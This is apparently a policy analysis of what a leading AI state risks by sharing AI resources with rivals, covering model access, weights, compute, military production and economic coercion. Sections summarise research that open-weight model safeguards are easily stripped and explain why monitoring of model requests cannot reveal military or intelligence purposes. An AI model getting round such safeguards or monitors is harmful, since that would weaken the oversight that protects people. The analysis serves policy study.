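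Sharing the system that designed a medicine is riskier than sharing the medicine. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites research showing that people can easily repurpose AI built for drug discovery to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Someone would still have to make the compounds, but the system would supply the designs, which a shipment of pills would not.

### Monitored access to a model

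With monitored access, the model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can watch requests and cut off users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the provider can also improve its safeguards when people find ways around them.

This arrangement discourages the most sensitive military uses, because an army that asked a rival's model to plan a strike would reveal the plan to the rival. The recipient is more likely to use the model for work that looks civilian, which includes much useful military work. A program that schedules deliveries can serve a supermarket chain or an army's supply corps, and the provider may see only a request for a scheduling program.

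Skilled labour is fungible too. If the model takes over routine coding at banks and hospitals, the defence ministry can hire the programmers who used to do it. A monitor that read every request from the banks and hospitals would find nothing wrong.

Even if the giver cuts off access, the recipient keeps any code, designs and analysis that the model has already produced.

### Claude in the Maven targeting system

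Armed forces usually want to run a model on their own networks, where the provider has much less control. The best-documented case is the American military's use of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts intelligence from drones, satellites and other sensors on a single map, marks possible targets, ranks the weapons that could hit them and lets a user order the strike.

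Claude has supplied Maven's language-model functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Language models in Maven appear to answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and to look for patterns across thousands of objects that other software has detected. An office worker relies on much the same abilities when asking Claude to summarise a pile of reports.

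Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in early 2026. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) carried a Washington Post report on Claude's role in the campaign.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from Claude. CSIS cites an anonymous official who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision (software that recognises objects in images). If those gains multiply, targeting became fifty times faster, yet the number of targets struck rose only tenfold. One likely reason is that aircraft and munitions limit how many targets a military can strike, however quickly analysts find them.

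In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American unit using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. Claude probably had little to do with that result, because Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks.

The model is also only one part of a large system. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000 users. A poor state that received Claude alone would have little to connect it to. A major rival already has sensors, weapons and staff, so the same model could add far more to its military power. Even a rival would need time to connect it. A senior Pentagon official said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

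AI's role in the war's most notorious strike, on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also cites a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, and none of these accounts establishes what Claude in particular contributed.

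The strategic value of faster targeting is also uncertain. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 13,000 targets were struck within a month. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and a conclusive victory was not in sight. A recipient of AI could likewise gain a lot of military power without gaining as much coercive power.

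Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it cannot see how the military uses Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and has no "kill switch". Anthropic was challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so it had a reason to stress how little control it keeps. If the statement is accurate, an American company could not monitor or stop its own government's use of its model. A leader that installed a model on a rival's network should expect no more control than that unless the hardware itself enforced limits.

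### Model weights

Once a recipient has a model's weights, the giver can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

Tests of recent open-weight models support this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks. They published the work through Anthropic, a competitor of the model's maker, Z.ai. But AISI also found that the safeguards on two other open-weight models hardly got in the way of its tests.

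The recipient still needs chips, electricity and engineers, but running a model on a single task can be very cheap. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost roughly $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the closed Claude models used for comparison. Neither open model completed the attack, even though the network had no active defenders. A well-protected target would be considerably harder.

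### How quickly capability spreads without a deal

A gift of weights adds only what the recipient could not already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, so the overall lag was about three months. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

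*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index and found an average overall lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI, the research group where Edwards and Emberson work, also tracks cybersecurity separately. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests.

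Test results differ on whether cyber capability spreads more slowly than general ability. The figures above might suggest that it does, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and about six months behind overall. AISI found a cyber lag of four to seven months for the open-weight models it tested, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The methods vary enough that a difference of a month or two means little.

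A lag of a few months can still help defenders. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and gave trusted defenders early access. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this kind of work.

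If a leader gave a rival the weights of a model it released eight months ago, the gift would add almost nothing, because on these estimates the rival could already download something about as good. The weights of the newest public model would be worth about three months of general progress, and perhaps six or seven months in cyber operations. Unreleased models could be worth more, since Raschka's method counts only models the public can use.

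The lags are short because developers keep releasing better open-weight models. If a deal to halt training also stopped these developers, a three-month lead could last for years, and weights would keep the value they soon lose in a race. A leader would therefore have to be more careful with weights during a halt than before one.

### Computing power

To use computing power, a recipient needs a model, engineers and, if it takes delivery of the chips, electricity. It can then run more copies of a model it already has or train a new one. Extra computing power helps a rival most when it has good models but few chips. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. On those figures, an amount equal to about a seventh of the American total would double China's.

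If the leader rents out time on its own machines, it can see how much the recipient uses and stop at any time. Delivering chips doesn't give it that control. How much the recipient gets over time also depends on how the deal defines its share. The amount of computing capacity the world adds has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A fixed percentage of that new capacity would grow just as fast, while a fixed number of chips would become a smaller part of the world's total.

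### AI research labour

A leader could also let a rival set tasks for AI systems that work as researchers. In the classification by Dennis and colleagues, this would count as access to AI systems, but the recipient would get discoveries as well as answers to questions, and some of those discoveries could have military value.

A recipient with model access might need little specialist expertise to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The work took the model about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The person directing it had a background in theoretical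 computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The finding cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. For the smallest version, the expected work to break a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger keys are still impractical to break. No one was using HAWK yet, so the finding did no damage.

Monitoring would be of limited help with research like this. A standards body and an intelligence agency would ask for the same work and differ in what they did with the result, so even a monitor who read every line of the model's work could not tell whether a weakness would be disclosed or kept secret. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published it a month later. An intelligence agency might have said nothing and waited for other governments to adopt HAWK.

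Human checking can slow the use of AI research. In a second project, Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A recipient that spent $1 billion a year on projects costing $100,000 each could fund 10,000 of them. If each took two people a month to check, the recipient would need almost 1,700 full-time checkers.

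Attack tools may avoid much of this delay because it is clear whether a break-in worked. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify than the AES result because the researchers could run it from start to finish. Research on medicines or materials needs laboratories and long trials, so civilian benefits could arrive later than new attack tools.

If the AI researchers run on the leader's machines, the leader can also see what they discover. A rival would therefore be unwilling to use them for its most secret projects, just as it would with monitored access. If the leader later stops supplying the labour, the rival still keeps any discoveries already made.

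The same amount of labour may also become more dangerous as models improve. Anthropic says that in one year models went from being unable to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The greatest risk may be research on AI itself. A recipient that used its share to build its own strong model would no longer depend on the leader, so the threat to withdraw the share would lose much of its force.

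### Small models and the "LLM Mirage"

These risks come mostly from powerful general models. Gupta and Reddie argue that governments pay too much attention to such models. They use "LLM Mirage" (LLM stands for large language model, the type that includes Claude) to describe the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to build it. They argue that limits on computing power barely affect smaller military systems.

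Gupta and Reddie's best example is Ukraine, whose military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs. Ukraine's models run on chips with roughly a fourteenth of the power of the H200, an advanced data-center chip. Gupta and Reddie also describe a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. They note that Chinese companies trained strong general models on chips that complied with US export controls.

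The Ukrainian case is good evidence that useful military AI can be small and cheap. But the software needs equipment to run on, so it makes an arsenal more valuable without replacing it. The Chinese dataset suggests interest in targeting warships, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a working weapon from it. The general models trained on permitted chips may mean only that the United States set its limits too high.

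The cyber evidence from 2026 counts against a strong version of the argument. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then among the most advanced closed models. Open-weight models followed some months later. Small models may be enough to recognise a ship, but new cyber capability still seems to come first from the most advanced general models. Gupta and Reddie themselves say they don't consider computing power irrelevant.

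Their argument becomes stronger as smaller systems catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of the most advanced AI within a year. If that pace continues, a limit on model size or computing power will delay many military uses but not prevent them.

Cheap weapons matter to a leader that shares AI wealth mainly because they can raise the offset cost, the amount the leader must spend to cancel one dollar of the rival's new arms. Gupta and Reddie describe systems costing thousands of dollars that can destroy ones costing millions. If the leader's forces consist mainly of expensive ships and aircraft, its offset cost may be several dollars. In the earlier example of gains of 4 and 10, raising the offset cost from 1 to 5 cuts the highest arming share the leader can tolerate from 40 percent to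 8 percent. The leader could bring the offset cost back down by buying cheap systems of its own.

Gupta and Reddie propose testing what a system can do instead of measuring how much computing power went into it. They would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining before it could identify military targets. This standard is more sensible for deciding which AI tools to share, but it doesn't help with cash, which the recipient can use to build a small targeting model that the leader never sees.

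### Comparing the shares

The ratings below are the author's judgement. They assume that the recipient already has a capable military and its own engineers, and receives only one kind of share. Shares can be more dangerous in combination, since chips are more useful to a recipient that also has a strong model's weights. Directness means how few steps separate the share from military or intelligence use. Revocability covers only the share itself, not what the recipient has already made or bought with it.

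| Share | Directness | Speed | Visibility to the giver | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Medium | Fast for software, slow for most weapons | Low | Future payments only |
| Finished goods, such as medicines | Low | Slow | High for the goods, low for the money they free | Future deliveries only |
| Monitored model access | Medium | Fast | High for requests, low for their purpose | High |
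| Model weights | High | Fast for cyber, slower for large military systems | Almost none | None |
| Rented computing power | Medium | Fast if the recipient has a model | Medium | High |
| Delivered chips | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| AI research labour on the giver's machines | High for cyber, medium elsewhere | Fast for cyber, slow for physical research | High for the work, low for its purpose | High for future work, none for discoveries |

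## How fast could AI output become physical military force?

Hacking, intelligence analysis and planning need little new hardware, so a state can put a better AI model to work on them fairly quickly. The American government worried enough about hacking to put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

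Faster analysis and planning make existing forces more effective without adding to them. To get more aircraft, ships or missiles, a state needs factories, materials, testing and trained crews. It can convert existing factories, which is fairly quick but can add only so much output, or build new ones, which has usually taken years. The case for very fast rearmament with AI depends mainly on building new factories much faster.

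### American factories in the Second World War

American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output doubled about every nine months on average.

Civilian industry produced much of the military equipment. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) describes how car makers, which made no military equipment before 1939, switched entirely to war production. Converted factories could make most of the trucks, jeeps and small items the armed forces needed, but ammunition required new plants because few commercial ones were suitable. Aircraft, tanks and warships came from both civilian factories and new plants that the government paid for.

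The conversion went badly at first. Car companies and the government clashed over money and authority, the companies lacked the right tools, designs kept changing, and materials ran short. Historians cited in *Industrial Mobilization* complain that the government helped build factories that had no chance of getting raw materials, and that locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. In November 1942 the government announced a plan for allotting steel, copper and aluminium, but it took full effect only in the third quarter of 1943. War production peaked in November 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor and more than four years after the war began in Europe. The United States had that much time because other countries were already fighting and its factories were out of bombing range.

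*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the growth of several industries before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column of the table converts these growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
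| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

American production of tanks and synthetic rubber grew fastest, partly because the country had made so little of either. Even with huge government investment, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build. Converting car plants to make weapons also raises output only until every plant has switched. After that, output can grow only as fast as the country adds factories and workers or learns to use them better.

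### Ukrainian drones since 2022

Ukraine made a few hundred drones in 2022 and expects to make about 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts output at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Output grew 2.75-fold in 2024 but would grow at most 1.75-fold in 2026 under the current plan. Growing 1.75-fold a year would still double output in about 15 months.

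President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a higher figure in July, putting output at 10 million drones a year and setting a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He may have been describing capacity rather than actual production. Just Security estimates that by early 2026 Ukraine could make more than 8 million small attack drones a year, although it made about 3 million in 2025. In October the defence ministry said that drone deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times the 2025 level (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). This doesn't mean that national production grew 3.7-fold, because one agency's purchases can rise faster than total output.

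Ukraine could grow this quickly because a small attack drone costs only $300 to $400, a workshop can assemble one, and factories abroad supplied many of the parts. Magnets, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still come largely from China, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). One Ukrainian manufacturer estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, finds that Western countries that want to mass-produce drones also depend heavily on Chinese rare earths.

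Ukraine's growth therefore suggests what a recipient of AI income could do while foreign suppliers were willing to sell. It is a poor guide to how fast a country could build an electronics industry from nothing.

Even with those suppliers, the industry may be close to its limit. Meduza reports that companies are short of capital and skilled workers, many of whom are abroad or at the front. Property owners are reluctant to rent out buildings that Russia might bomb. Ukraine also makes far fewer of the larger drones. In August it was producing about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, based on figures in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukraine still depends on Western deliveries for air defence.

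### Robots that build factories

AI could speed up the design of weapons as well as their production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems doing research would probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Its examples of what might follow include deadly drones the size of insects. It predicts slower progress in fields that need long or expensive experiments, and weapons tests are often long or expensive.

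MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth. At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to work with them. If AI and robots could do almost all skilled human work, factories could produce more factories, power plants, chips and robots without waiting for more workers, and each round of growth would add to the capacity for the next.

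By one estimate, output could double every few years or even every few months. The slower figure is consistent with current construction times of about one to three years for a power plant or an advanced factory. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories were doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years.

The argument that AI output could become military force within months depends on how quickly robots could pay for themselves. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It does $250,000 worth of work a year, costs $25,000 to run, and pays for itself in less than six months. If owners spent all their profits on more robots, the number of robots could double in that time. But this assumes that factories can make robots that quickly and that the price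 of the work doesn't fall. As robots took over more jobs, competition would push that price down, and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself.

Binder's estimate depends less on wages. It uses records of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, which show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of everything, including more of those three. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. People now consume about four-fifths of output because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

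Binder's estimate is cautious in assuming no new technology, but generous in assuming robots that can do every industrial job. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

An economy like this could convert part of its industry to arms and keep expanding the rest, so it would not face the ceiling that wartime America faced. A small head start would also matter more. If output doubles every year, a state that starts two years earlier has four times the output of its rival.

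### Power, gearboxes and trained crews

Yearly doubling would not begin as soon as capable AI arrived, because the robots and automated factories would not exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. The machine tools needed to make robots would be scarce from the start.

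Denain and Rivière study this early period, leaving out robots that build robots and assuming people run the factories. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The supply of precision gearboxes for their joints limits further production most, and is now enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though refitting an American car plant can take six to ten months.

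If demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 5 to 10 million. Drone production could rise from 16 million in 2025 to between 100 and 200 million a year by then. A very large increase in cheap weapons would therefore be possible without an industrial explosion.

Mineral shortages look like a later problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and a switch to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Copper could become scarce later, at a scale of growth that few military plans depend on. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising world energy use a hundredfold with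 today's solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times the estimated resources. They expect better mining and substitutes to fill the gap.

New weapons also have to work in the field. American engineers kept revising their weapons during the Second World War as they learned to mass-produce them, and simulation can replace only some of that experience. Armies then have to train units and reorganise around the new equipment, which many fail to do. Weapons that steer themselves would need fewer crews, but an army would still have to supply, repair and command them.

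The fast and slow estimates mostly describe different periods. For the first few years, the growth rates of wartime industries are probably the better guide. A rival would probably see a lot of unusual construction in those years, before capacity began to double every year.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. Against a nuclear-armed rival, even that might not give a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* sets two conditions for superintelligent AI to give its first developer such an advantage. The gain in military capability must be sudden, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or interfere, and the AI must undermine a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The paper accepts these conditions to criticise the case for racing,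 and does not argue that AI could meet them.

Retaliation is hard to rule out because an attacker has to stop practically every weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 200 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, and that an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying any one of them before launch. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. If missile defences also stop 90 percent of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of a nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory.

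The threatened state could also build more missiles. With 2,000 missiles, the chance that none gets through falls back to about 14 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an industrial explosion could enlarge nuclear arsenals. Larger arsenals would make a war more destructive, but they could also help a state preserve its deterrent.

These calculations treat each missile's fate as independent of the others. AI might change that by breaking into the network that carries launch orders, which could disable many missiles at once. It might also find submarines and mobile launchers by combining faint signals from many sensors, though better analysis can't find a submarine that no sensor has detected. The hacking results from 2026 involve browsers, a simulated company network and ciphers, all of which are easier to practise on than a nuclear command system. An attacker could not rehearse the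 whole operation, and the other side could change its codes or move its launchers at any time. AI may well weaken nuclear deterrence, but the evidence so far is far from showing that AI could defeat it.

Even if AI could never provide a decisive advantage, fear of one could start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leading state's data centers and chip plants before that happened, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

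Nuclear weapons also protect a state's survival better than they protect its influence. Even if a state has a secure deterrent, a rival could still use mass-produced drones to intimidate neighbours that have no nuclear weapons.

### How much warning would a rival have?

Suppose states A and B have equal AI output and equally large industries, as a generous sharing deal might leave them. Each has an arsenal worth 60 percent of what its industry makes in a year. State A retools in secret, then switches 30 percent of its industry to arms. It takes this output from consumption, so its industry keeps growing as fast as B's. If capacity doubles every T years, the arms that A makes in the first t years, measured in years of its original output, come to

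**0.3 × (T / 0.69) × (2^(t/T) − 1).**

State A has twice as many arms as B when this reaches 0.6. After State B notices, it needs six months to retool, and then it also puts 30 percent of its industry into arms. The third column shows how soon B must notice to keep A from getting more than twice as many arms. The last column shows how large A's lead becomes if B notices only when A has twice as many.

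| Capacity doubles every | A has twice B's arms after | Time B has to notice | A's largest lead if B notices late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 22 months | 16 months | 2.3 to 1 |
| Year | 15 months | 9 months | 2.7 to 1 |
| Two months | 6.4 months | 2 weeks | 9.8 to 1 |

If industry doubles every year instead of every ten years, B loses only about seven months of warning, because A starts with the same factories in both cases. If it doubles every two months, B has almost no time, and responding late does B far more harm. But an industry that grew so quickly could probably also retool quickly. If B needed only one month to retool, it would have more than five months to notice.

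B might also detect A's retooling before any weapons appeared, which could give B several more months. That would depend on how well B could inspect A's factories.

Warning time also depends on the size of existing arsenals relative to yearly output. If both states' industries had grown eightfold while their arsenals stayed the same, State A could get twice as many arms as State B in two to three months at any of the three growth rates. Eightfold growth takes 30 years if capacity doubles every ten years, and states normally renew their forces in that time. It takes three years if capacity doubles every year, and six months if it doubles every two months. State B would then respond too late unless it already had arms factories standing ready.

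A state planning to arm would also have reason to wait. If A took the 30 percent from investment instead of consumption, in an economy that reinvested everything, its growth rate would fall by roughly 30 percent. By the time B's industry had doubled a little more than three times, A's would be half the size of B's. A would do better to build ordinary factories first and convert them to arms production as late as possible. Until then, its industry would look just like a peaceful state's, and B would have to judge the danger by how quickly A could convert its factories.

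## Can wealth coerce without being turned into weapons?

A state whose factories far outproduce its rival's can put pressure on the rival without converting any of its own factories to make weapons. It can threaten to stop supplying goods the rival needs, or keep growing until the rival is too small by comparison to resist. Neither requires a larger military budget, so a rival that watched only for tanks and missiles would miss both.

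### The power to stop an exchange

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state gains influence over a trading partner when it can interrupt their trade with less harm to itself than to the partner. Other economists rarely cited the book at first, but the economist Barry Eichengreen explains that the field it started, now called geoeconomics, has since become prominent.

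Suppose A supplies B with software that B cannot easily replace, and if the arrangement ended, A would lose 1 and B would lose 20. A can threaten to stop because it would lose little by doing so, and B does better to grant any demand that would lose it less than 20. If each would lose 20, A's threat would be harder to believe, and B could make the same threat in return.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measure this kind of power by how unequally two countries depend on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They find that countries build up more of it when relations worsen, because they expect disputes.

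AI income payments are an extreme case because the giver saves money by stopping them. The recipient's only protection is whatever it provides in return. A rival that halted its AI programme in exchange for payments could threaten to restart it, but if restarting takes a year and the payments can stop overnight, the giver is in the stronger position.

Dependence can also grow while the share stays the same. A government that moves its tax office onto a foreign AI model could go back to human staff after a month. After five years, many of those staff would have left and the government might not have trained replacements, so a supplier's threat to withdraw the model would be more serious. Monitored model access suits a giver worried about weapons because the giver can revoke it, but the giver can also threaten to revoke it to coerce the recipient.

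How much a state loses when a supplier cuts it off depends on its next best option. Raschka estimates that a state that lost access to the best American models in December 2026 could switch to an open-weight model about three months behind them. That limits the leverage of any one model provider, but the state would still need chips to run the replacement.

### Network hubs and AI chips

Hirschman's argument concerns what two trading partners would each lose if their trade stopped. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that power can also come from the shape of a whole network. Global networks for money, goods and information tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can pressure countries that hardly trade with it. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied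 to foreign firms, including some that might have had no presence in the United States. These penalties mattered because the United States is important in the global financial network.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers, has served both purposes. After the September 11 attacks, the United States used information from SWIFT to target groups that funded terrorism. In 2012, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

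A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and institutions that let it use the hub to coerce other countries. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could obtain information from internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. An AI company that served many foreign governments would be a similar hub. Its records could show what those governments were working on, but its home government would need legal powers to see the records or stop the service.

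For advanced AI chips, the United States has such powers and uses them. Many of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, but Nvidia, the company that designs them, is American, and US law also covers resale between other countries. The rules changed several times in 2026:

- In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The bureau had presumed that it would deny licences for them, but would now consider each application separately.
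- In May, the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a site elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023.
- On November 16, the government announced that sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, because of the risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get one, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

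The November rule also covers rented computing power. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centers anywhere in the world will need an American licence to rent out large amounts of computing power on advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies will therefore no longer be able to avoid the controls just by renting the chips in another country.

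Denying chips to a rival weakens it but does not by itself make it comply with demands. A permanent ban would leave the United States with little to offer in return for a concession. Case-by-case licensing is better suited to coercion because the government can grant or withhold each licence. The November rule also gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026).

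China's government called the rule "economic coercion", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). But China has chokepoints too. A week later it extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China was waiting to see how the United States enforced the rule and keeping its options for retaliation open. Each country can hurt the other's industry, which makes both more cautious.

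The chip controls have also failed to keep all restricted chips out of China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. They point out that China reports importing 75 times as much Taiwanese server equipment, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Some of the equipment is ordinary servers, but the prices of servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia suggest that many contain AI chips.

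Within weeks, Nvidia reportedly responded to the new rule by telling manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Over time, such controls could weaken the hub that makes them possible, because each new restriction gives China another reason to continue building its own AI chip industry.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

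A state might gain more power by growing its economy than by cutting others off. Tom Davidson asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) whether the leader in AI could produce almost everything the world makes without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. A nuclear deterrent might keep a rival from gaining a decisive military advantage, but it would not stop the rival's economy from growing.

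In recent history, economies have doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. If AI and robots took over most work, the growth rate could rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

His simplest illustration uses the formula

**output at time t = Y / (1 − kYt),**

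where Y is a country's starting output and k is the same for every country. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts at 60 and another at 40. By the time the first has grown tenfold to 600, the second has reached only 100. When the first reaches 6,000, the second is at about 118, and the larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60 percent to 98 percent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

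Trade weakens this result because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output or belong to a bloc with more than half. Davidson thinks the AI leader could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

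But no country is self-sufficient. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to replace what it now gets from abroad, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. A country with more than half of world output would then keep that share, and with output doubling every year it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

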